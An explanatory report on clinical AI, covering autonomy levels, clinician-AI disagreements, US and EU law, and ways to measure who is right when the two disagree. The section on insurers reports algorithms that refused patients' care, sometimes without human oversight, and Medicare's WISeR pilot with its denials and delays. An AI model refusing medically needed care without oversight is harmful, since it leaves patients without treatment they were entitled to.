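# Who decides when clinical AI and clinicians disagree, and how much AI may do alone

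## Clinical AI, autonomy and disagreement: the basic terms

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients. Most of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations and leaves the action to them. A smaller part is autonomous, meaning its output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. The software's output sometimes conflicts with a clinician's judgment about a patient, and somebody then needs the authority to decide.

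*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) gives a simple case. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid gland with ultrasound and sees a nodule, or lump, that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the clinician accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy and further care. If the clinician overrides the flag, which means acting against the AI's recommendation, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the clinician overrides the AI and it turns out to be right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the clinician may be liable for the delay.

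Disagreements like the one over this hypothetical patient are easy to find in real clinics. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules* (Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of a commercial tool, Koios DS, with an expert panel's on 276 nodules at Jena University Hospital in Germany. The software advised a needle biopsy for 118 nodules and the panel for 106, but both advised one for only 78. For 68 nodules, about a quarter of the total, one advised a biopsy and the other didn't.

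Koios DS also has a module that adjusts its risk score. With the module on, the software advised only 69 biopsies, and its conflicts with the panel rose to 91. In most of them, the panel was now the more cautious side, favouring a biopsy when the software advised against one.

### Kinds of clinical AI

A risk score estimates the chance of a bad event from data in the electronic health record, the software in which hospitals keep patient data and usually place orders. A common target is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The score affects care only through what the hospital has told staff to do when it is high, such as seeing the patient at once or starting fluids. Hospitals across the US adopted a sepsis model from the record-software company Epic, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than marketed, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam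 room*. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that its second version performs better.

Image readers classify what is on a scan or photograph. Their results can influence whether a patient has a biopsy, and regulators treat them as medical devices. Toro-Tobon notes that risk scores are often not regulated this way because hospitals build many of them locally.

Language models work mainly with text, though many now read images too. They summarise records, draft visit notes and answer clinical questions. Their influence on care is harder to see than a flag on a scan, because a clinician who decides from a summary may never learn what it left out. They can also do the work of image-analysis tools. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, Kotan and Evren (2026) uploaded ultrasound images of 1,009 nodules to an ordinary ChatGPT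 subscription, which is not a medical device, and asked for a risk category.

An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal, using other software to do so. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of an agent that is asked to improve a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It retrieves the guidelines, assesses bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and proposes a monitoring schedule. They stress most the distinction between recommending and executing, and say that current agents mostly gather information and prepare the work while humans take the final decision. Some agents already deal with patients directly. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent called Sofiya phones people before a stenting procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The director of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months.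 A Mount Sinai nurse, however, testified to the city council that nurses still have to check its work.

The label "agentic AI" is a poor guide to how much a clinical system may do alone or who decides when it and a clinician disagree. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) found no shared definition of the term in healthcare among its interviewees, some of whom rejected the word "agentic" for most current systems.

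### A scale of autonomy

When considering who has authority, it helps to ask what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing. At the low end of the autonomy scale, the AI's output has no effect on the patient until a person acts on it, while at the high end the AI's decision takes effect unless a person stops it.

1. Information only. The software finds or displays facts and the clinician draws the conclusions. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which lets clinicians put questions to a patient's record, belongs here. One physician there reported that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team reach a definitive diagnosis.

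2. Recommendation. The software proposes a conclusion or a next step, and a clinician accepts or rejects it. Koios DS is an example. Its US regulatory record, which Innolitics reproduces, describes it as an adjunct to the ultrasound examination.

3. Action subject to veto. The action will go ahead, but a clinician has a chance to stop it first. Clean examples are hard to find, though hospital rules can turn a mere alert into something close. At a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a sepsis flag came up for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. He refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.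 The software had ordered nothing, but treatment would have followed from its flag if nobody had objected.

4. Action under general supervision. The software keeps adjusting care, and a clinician reviews how things are going over time without approving each step. The nearest everyday service is probably automated insulin dosing. A US billing code, which AAPC's *CPT® 0740T, Under Remote Insulin Dose Calculation and Monitoring System* summarises, covers a clinician setting up an algorithm that calculates and adjusts a patient's doses, and teaching the patient to use it. It is an imperfect example, since the code still describes a recommendation system, with the patient rather than the clinician at the receiving end.

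5. Action without review. No clinician looks at the case before the output takes effect. DERM, an AI system in use in England's National Health Service (NHS), analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions from patients with suspected cancer. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician reading the images, as NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains. If it labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

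DERM can clear a lesion as benign without a clinician but can't diagnose cancer alone, so the main concern is a missed cancer. When DERM clears a lesion, no clinician has looked at it since the referral, so nobody can disagree with the result. This is presumably why its use is conditional. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* limits that use to three years while more evidence is collected. A professional must also review results for patients with black or brown skin, in whom skin cancer is rarer and the evidence on DERM is less certain. NHS England also suggests that new sites consider starting with a human second read.

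Other scales use these terms differently. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes for US medical services, revised its scale in May 2026. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* divides software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and splits autonomous software into three levels. Level III software starts an action that continues unless a clinician intervenes. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the action beforehand. At Level I, a clinician still has to implement or reject each recommendation. A product can therefore have "autonomous" in its billing code but take no action by itself, and this report would call it decision support. AMA's code panel has now accepted 43 codes classified under this scale, according to *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

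A similar confusion probably explains why *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* states flatly that fully autonomous AI systems do not exist in clinical settings. That may well be true of systems that manage a patient from start to finish, but DERM and the Utah pilots, in which AI renews prescriptions, show that AI does make some single decisions autonomously.

Autonomy is also different from danger. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents by the harm an error could do, from administrative confusion to immediate injury. For example, an agent that books appointments with no supervision may be safer than a tool that only recommends drug doses to a tired doctor.

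### What a disagreement can be about

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe disagreement as a clash between an AI system's recommendation and the course of action the clinician has in mind. This description covers quite different kinds of dispute.

The disagreement may be over a finding, meaning what is on the scan. *Preliminary analysis of AI-based thyroid nodule evaluation in a non-subspecialist endocrinology setting* (Fernández Velasco, Estévez Asensio and colleagues, 2025) compared the Koios DS software with general endocrinologists on 75 nodules. The software classed 80% of the nodules as solid and 1% as spongy, while the doctors classed 36% as solid and 39% as spongy. These differences affect the score under TI-RADS, the American system that both used, which gives points for each feature. A spongy nodule gets no points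 for its composition and a solid one gets two. The total, together with the nodule's size, determines whether to biopsy.

A dispute over diagnosis is about what a finding means, such as whether it is a cyst or cancer. Hart's dispute was over treatment. Everyone agreed that the woman's blood pressure was too low, but they disagreed about whether fluids were the way to raise it. Other disputes are over urgency, which is most of what DERM determines when it moves a patient off the urgent pathway. Some are over whether to act at all.

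Disagreements about diagnosis are the kind that later events can settle most cleanly, because a pathologist can examine the tissue, but only if someone has taken a sample. In Jena, only six of the 276 nodules had a laboratory result. Most of the rest counted as benign because they stayed stable on ultrasound for 24 months or because a nuclear scan showed a type that is rarely cancerous. In Kotan and Evren's study, ChatGPT's categories implied a biopsy for 469 nodules and the radiologists' for 993. The radiologists' figure is so high partly because every patient was already having a biopsy. The cells looked benign in 945 cases, which is good evidence but not proof. Surgery gave a definitive answer for only 73 nodules, 48 of them cancers, and ChatGPT had put all 48 in its high-risk group. That is encouraging, but most of the 524 disputed biopsies still have no final answer. The investigators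 also did not record which version of the model they used.

Findings are usually checked against the judgment of other experts, who also disagree with each other. Wehmann and colleagues cite a study in which four experienced readers scored nodules with an agreement of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After sessions of reading together, their agreement rose to 0.57, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve.

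Disagreements about treatment and urgency are harder to settle, because the patient gets only one course of care. Nobody will ever know what the fluids would have done to Hart's patient. A trial can show which policy works better across many patients, but not which choice would have been better for her.

Whether to act depends partly on people's preferences. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a consensus statement from British specialist bodies (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), says that fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, and that most of those are tiny, slow cancers that rarely affect survival. For an indeterminate nodule between one and two centimetres, it accepts either a biopsy or a repeat ultrasound, depending on local protocol. A clinician who prefers to wait and an AI that recommends a biopsy can therefore both be within the guidance. Even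 finding a cancer later wouldn't prove that an early biopsy was the better choice, since that cancer might never have caused harm. In Jena, five of the 27 nodules that the panel put in the highest risk category were followed up instead of biopsied because the patient asked for this.

### The basic accuracy measures

When an answer can be checked, a few standard measures describe how often a tool is right. In an invented example, an AI reads 1,000 nodules, 50 of which are cancer.

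| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the nodule | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the AI flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless nodules that it does not flag, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Its flags on the other 190 harmless nodules are false positives, and the five cancers it missed are false negatives.

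An endocrinologist who sees a flag needs to know how many flagged nodules are cancer. Here it is 45 of 235, or 19%. Although the AI has 90% sensitivity, about four in five of its flags are wrong, because harmless nodules are so much more common. In a surgical clinic where half the nodules are cancer, about 82% of the same software's flags would be right if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The AI's accuracy therefore can't be summed up in one number that holds across clinics. In Jena, sensitivity couldn't even be calculated, because follow-up found no cancers.

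Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated AI gives each of 100 nodules a 20% chance of cancer, about 20 of them will be cancer. When a clinician and a calibrated AI disagree, the clinician should give more weight to the AI's answer if its confidence is 90% than if it is 55%. Calibration alone isn't enough. If an AI gave every nodule in the table a 5% risk, matching the overall cancer rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish one nodule from another.

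### Who decides now

Today the licensed clinician normally makes the final decision. Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but argues that this is a poor safeguard. For AI agents, Dinc and Ardic also give clinicians the final decision, saying that licensed professionals may accept, modify or reject the advice and remain responsible for the patient.

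The employer's rules limit that authority, sometimes tightly. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams. Both statements can be true, because the nurse may disagree with an alert once he has evaluated it. Authority also depends on rank. Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but a physician had to order something else. Passing a case to a person with more authority, expertise or time is called escalation, and in Henderson it happened only because the physician was within earshot.

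One argument for leaving the decision with clinicians is that they have information the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, points out that models mostly rely on the electronic record, which doesn't show how a patient walks or answers questions.

Even so, more capable AI makes the arrangement harder to justify. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems working alone beat humans who had access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. If that held in the clinic, clinicians' departures from the AI would on balance make decisions worse, and there would be a strong case for deference, which means following the AI because it is more likely to be right. The result may not carry over, because the tasks covered a narrow part of practice and many participants had never used an advanced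 system before.

Clinicians' time is also scarce. In 2023/24, more than 650,000 people in England were referred to the urgent skin cancer pathway, and 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. NHS England estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from that pathway. Having a dermatologist check each of those discharges would use up much of the time saved.

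## What the law lets clinical AI decide

No US statute lists the decisions AI may make alone. Anyone designing a clinical service has to work this out from device law, which governs what software a company may sell; state licensing law, which governs who may practise medicine; and insurance rules about who may refuse to pay for care. A system can comply with one of these and violate another. The European Union comes closer to a single rule in Article 14 of its AI Act, but that article won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

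### When US software counts as a medical device

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the US usually needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list four conditions. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

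1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or monitor, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

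All software that analyses medical images fails the first condition. Koios DS analyses ultrasound images, so it is a device even though a clinician decides what to do with its advice. FDA reads this condition broadly, so software that only measures a structure on a scan also fails, as does software that looks for signs of decline in hourly heart rate readings. Routine vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't count as a pattern under this condition.

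Sepsis alerts fail for a different reason. Even when they use only the patient's record, FDA treats an alarm for a life-threatening condition as a specific diagnosis delivered to someone with little time to check it. The agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and says this bias increases when a decision is urgent. By this reasoning, the kind of software behind the dispute over fluids in Henderson is a device. In practice, as Toro-Tobon noted, hospital-built scores often escape such regulation.

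FDA's January 2026 guidance loosened the third condition a little. FDA still holds that software should offer a clinician options, and that software giving one specific answer directs the clinician's judgment, fails the condition and is therefore a device. But it no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA was imposing conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

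The agency's examples show how narrow this exception is. Software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA will regulate it. Software may estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but estimating the risk over the next 24 hours falls outside the exception because it would support an urgent decision. In every exempt case, a clinician considers the output before anyone acts on it.

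FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, as National Law Review points out. This makes it harder to plan for disagreement, since a clinician's preference for another reasonable course is some evidence that more than one option is appropriate. British guidance on thyroid nodules, for instance, accepts either a biopsy or a repeat scan in some cases. If FDA agreed that both were appropriate, software that worked from the radiologist's written findings and offered only the biopsy would fall outside the exception, so listing both would be safer.

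### Where AI agents fall

FDA's published examples describe what software does and don't address AI agents as a class. The four conditions apply to each software function separately, so a single agent may be partly a device. Dinc and Ardic's blood-thinner agent could stay outside device regulation if it shows a doctor its reasons and a list of options. An agent that books the follow-up appointment is probably outside too, because the Cures Act also excludes administrative support.

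If the agent then changes the dose by itself, it is no longer recommending anything to a professional, and nobody can review the basis for the change before it takes effect. It therefore fails the third and fourth conditions. The exception for single answers doesn't apply, because it also requires meeting the fourth. On any natural reading of the conditions, autonomous clinical AI that diagnoses or treats is a device. FDA may decide not to enforce its rules against a particular product, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on that.

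Software that advises patients directly also fails the third condition, because its user isn't a health professional. One of FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

The conditions also depend on the software's intended use, which leaves a gap around general chatbots, such as the ChatGPT subscription that Kotan and Evren used. A hospital that builds such a chatbot into its thyroid clinic can't assume the vendor has done the testing the FDA would expect of a device.

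### Whether AI may prescribe

Clearance lets a company sell a product for a stated use, but it doesn't license the product to practise medicine. Federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and the states decide who holds such a licence.

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the federal half of this arrangement so that the word "practitioner" could include AI. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, a system would need both authority to prescribe under the relevant state's statute and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation. The bill accepts several routes through FDA, including emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval. The bill alone would not allow AI to prescribe anywhere, because a state would still have to authorise it.

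Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. By April 2026 it had no cosponsors and no further action, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238, 2025) is meant to "clarify" that AI can qualify to prescribe drugs. That word suggests the sponsor thinks current law may already allow this, but a hospital's lawyers would probably want a firmer legal basis. For now, AI prescribing depends on special permission from a state, such as Utah's waiver for its pilots. Even if H.R. 238 passed, it would be unclear whether such a waiver counts as authority under a state statute.

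### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates the same products under its medical device law and will in future also regulate them under the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so most AI that reads medical images or recommends treatment will be high-risk.

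Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For a thyroid tool, the developer would at least have to tell the endocrinologist which kinds of nodule the tool handles badly.

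Overseers must also be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the treatment. An insulin controller that shuts off overnight may be more dangerous than one that falls back to a fixed dose, so the developer has to work out the fallback in advance.

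These rules do not require a clinician to approve each case. Article 14 scales oversight to the system's risk, context and level of autonomy, which implies that some autonomy is lawful. A skin lesion reader that cleared patients by itself, as DERM does in England, could in principle comply. But it is hard to see how anyone would reverse a wrong result that no clinician had seen. A hospital using such a system would have to create opportunities for oversight, perhaps by rereading a sample of cleared cases or making it easy for patients to return.

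Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The nurse in Henderson had the competence but not the authority to order another treatment. An EU hospital that relied on someone in his position for oversight would have a weak case that it had complied.

These duties are not yet in force for medical devices because a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by July 29, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as August 2, 2028, a year later than before. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that control access to essential services, the date is December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on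 AI has been published* explains that the delay covers all the high-risk duties in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These include Articles 14 and 26. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place first.

Until then, the EU's device law still applies, and a product without the required device certification can't go on the market. A hospital signing a five-year contract today should ask for Article 14's controls anyway, because most of the contract will run after the deadline.

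### When an insurer's software disagrees with the clinician

Even when a clinician overrules the hospital's AI, the insurer's AI can still block payment for the treatment. Many US insurers require prior authorization, which means they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval beforehand. Several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over algorithms that refused care, often without human oversight, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

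California responded with SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, which covers health plans, disability insurers and their contractors. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary (DLA Piper, *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers*, 2024). According to the California Senate page on the bill, this person must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, and the rule covers delaying or modifying care as well as refusing it. Insurers may still use AI to gather records and sort requests. The law has some force because a wilful violation of the state's health plan act is a crime.

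SB 1120 doesn't govern traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare had rarely used prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot began with 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, and CMS later postponed two.

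A doctor in one of these states who wants to provide such a service can request approval first, and a technology company under contract to CMS reviews the request, with the help of AI, against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The doctor can also treat first and send the bill, in which case the same company reviews the records before Medicare pays. Either way, the contractor that handles Medicare's claims follows the company's decision, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The doctor can still treat the patient after a refusal, but must warn the patient that Medicare isn't expected to pay, and many patients will presumably not go ahead.

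Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in May 2026 that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the auditor also found CMS should have sent the rule to Congress before it took effect.

#### What WISeR requires of human reviewers

WISeR's software may approve a request alone, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* presents automatic approval as the aim wherever possible. But a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money and sometimes exposes a patient to a useless procedure. When acting alone, WISeR's software may only let care go ahead, whereas DERM may take someone off an urgent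 pathway.

The company normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. If Medicare then refuses the claim itself, the doctor or patient can appeal.

CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews, so they earn money only from refusals. CMS says this incentive is limited because a company earns nothing from a refusal that the doctor or patient overturns on appeal and bears the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can cut their pay or end their contracts. But records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. EFF also argues that AI recommendations often influence the people who are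 supposed to check them.

#### Denials and complaints

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved later. Some of these reversals may be physicians overruling a bad AI, and others may have happened because doctors left out documents the first time, but the figures don't separate the two. In the private plans known as Medicare Advantage, insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, though those plans cover a different mix of services.

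EFF's records show that two of the six companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Doctors can resubmit requests without limit, so the number of patients may be smaller. EFF is campaigning against the programme, but the figures come from CMS's files.

The same files contain many complaints about delay. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited, and one doctor reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare requires for payment. Hanson describes letters in which CMS complained to four of the companies. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that no decision letters had gone out. It wrote to Virtix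 about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

Ohio's company, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. This at least favoured patients, but early approvals in Ohio may be no evidence of the software's quality.

In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. A Democratic senator who opposes the pilot published the survey, and hospitals have their own reasons to dislike the pilot. Still, individual accounts fit the pattern. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who traveled ten hours over two trips to get one spinal injection, because he didn't learn that he needed approval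 until he arrived the first time.

The best evidence on how care changed comes from health records, which researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients received spinal steroid injections 15% less often than expected in the first half of 2026, and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, which would probably have reduced treatment even if people had done all the reviewing.

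#### The government's defence

CMS says the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers and only checks claims against existing rules. CMS chose services with a record of fraud or overuse, such as keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, which can cause pain, bleeding and infection without helping the patient. It left out emergency care and anything that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said that paying for clinically inappropriate care is "just not something we should accept as Americans". He expected approval rates to differ at first from Medicare Advantage's. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which quotes him, also reports a plan to exempt doctors who get approval at least 90% of the time.

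The companies mostly blame the rushed start. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its faults were technical and did not affect clinical review.

This defence has some merit. Much of what went wrong was ordinary administrative failure, such as portals that didn't open and letters that weren't sent. Having a human review every refusal doesn't fix those problems. The records are much weaker evidence that the AI misjudged patients. To show whether it did, CMS would have to publish how often reviewing clinicians reject the software's advice and how often refusals are overturned on appeal. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked CMS for approval, refusal and appeal figures for each state (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026).

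The pilot may end before the question can be answered. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, but the stopgap law that funds the government expires on December 11, and Democrats, who led the repeal effort, take control of both chambers on January 3. If the pilot survives, it could expand to cancer treatment and air ambulances, which a June 2025 CMS planning document lists among possible additions. A wait of several weeks could be far more serious for those than for a back injection.

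### A checklist for US services

The entries for device clearance follow FDA's four conditions and its stated enforcement policy. State law can add further limits.

| What the AI does | Licensed person needed? | Device clearance needed? | Special waiver needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists options for a clinician, using records and guidelines, and shows its reasons | Yes, to decide | No | No |
| Gives a clinician one non-urgent recommendation | Yes, to decide | Yes, unless only one option is clinically appropriate | No |
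| Reads a scan or raises an urgent alarm for a clinician | Yes, to decide | Yes | No |
| Diagnoses or changes treatment without case-by-case approval | Depends on state law | Yes | Yes, if state law reserves the act for a licensed person |
| Issues or renews a prescription by itself | Yes, under ordinary rules | Yes, on FDA's conditions | Yes, from the state |
| Approves payment under WISeR | No | No | No |
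| Refuses payment on medical grounds, under WISeR or SB 1120 | Yes, for every refusal | No | No waiver is available |

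## Measuring who is right when clinician and AI disagree

The law often requires a licensed person to make the final decision, but that doesn't make the person right. To decide whether to trust its AI or its clinicians when they disagree, a hospital needs to know how often each is right in those cases. It will probably start by comparing their overall accuracy, but that mostly reflects cases where the two agree, and there it makes no difference whose answer the hospital follows.

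### A worked example

Suppose an AI and a group of clinicians assess the same 1,000 patients for a disease and answer yes or no for each. The AI is right in 94% of cases and the clinicians in 90%. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree. Agreements add equally to both scores, so the AI's 40 additional correct answers all come from the disagreements.

If the AI and the clinicians disagree about 100 patients, their correct answers for those patients must add up to 100 and differ by 40, so the AI is right for 70 and the clinicians for 30. If they disagree about 160, the AI is right for 100 and the clinicians for 60.

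| | 100 disagreements | 160 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 870 | 840 |
| Only the AI right | 70 | 100 |
| Only the clinicians right | 30 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |

As a formula, with A for the AI's accuracy, C for the clinicians' and D for the share of cases in dispute:

AI's share of disputes won = 1/2 + (A − C) / 2D

This gives 70% when D is 10% and 62.5% when D is 16%. D can't exceed 16% at these accuracies, because the AI makes 60 mistakes and the clinicians make 100, and D is highest when they never make a mistake on the same patient. If the clinicians also made all 60 of the AI's mistakes, they would disagree with the AI about only 40 patients, and the AI would be right every time.

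A clinic that always followed the AI would be right for 940 patients in either column. If someone could pick the right side in every dispute, the clinic would be right for 970 patients in the first column and all 1,000 in the second. Examining disagreements therefore helps most when the AI and the clinicians make mistakes on different patients. An agreement rate, such as those from Utah's prescribing pilots, gives only D, not who was right when the two disagreed.

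### When one kind of mistake is worse

So far the example treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed disease does ten times as much harm. In 50 of the 100 disagreements, only the clinician diagnoses the disease, and in the other 50, only the AI does. The AI is right 70% of the time in each group.

When only the clinician flags disease, following the AI would miss 15 sick patients, causing 150 units of harm, while following the clinician would raise 35 false alarms, causing 35 units. The clinician should prevail in these cases despite being wrong more than twice as often as the AI. When only the AI flags disease, following it would cause 15 units of harm and following the clinician would cause 350. Across both kinds of disagreement, always following the AI would cause 165 units of harm, while acting whenever either one flags disease would cause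 50.

If a missed disease is k times as harmful as a false alarm, a diagnosis of disease should prevail whenever its chance of being right is above 1/(1 + k), which is about 9% when k is 10. If clinicians are right in 30% of the cases where they diagnose disease and the AI does not, their diagnosis should prevail once k is above 2.3.

The right value of k depends on the decision. It is high for sepsis and much lower for a small thyroid nodule, because most thyroid cancers rarely affect survival. A hospital should also count the two directions of disagreement separately, because the AI may be much better in one than in the other.

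### What studies of clinicians, AI and both have found

Most studies compare overall scores, and few publish the four numbers in each column of the table. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) say in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that they know of no hospital that has published these numbers for a language model and its own unaided clinicians.

The best-known recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers took the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians to list possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the AI. The table shows how often o1 and each physician listed the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

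| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. If exactly one of them was right about 15 patients, o1 was right in 12 of those disagreements and the physician in 3. If exactly one was right about 35, the split was 22 to 13. The published accuracies fit both splits, and a hospital would want very different rules in the two cases. By the time patients were admitted, o1's lead over the better physician was only two patients.

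Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the study tested second opinions on a diagnosis, not real-time decisions or patient management. The physicians in the comparison also worked only from text.

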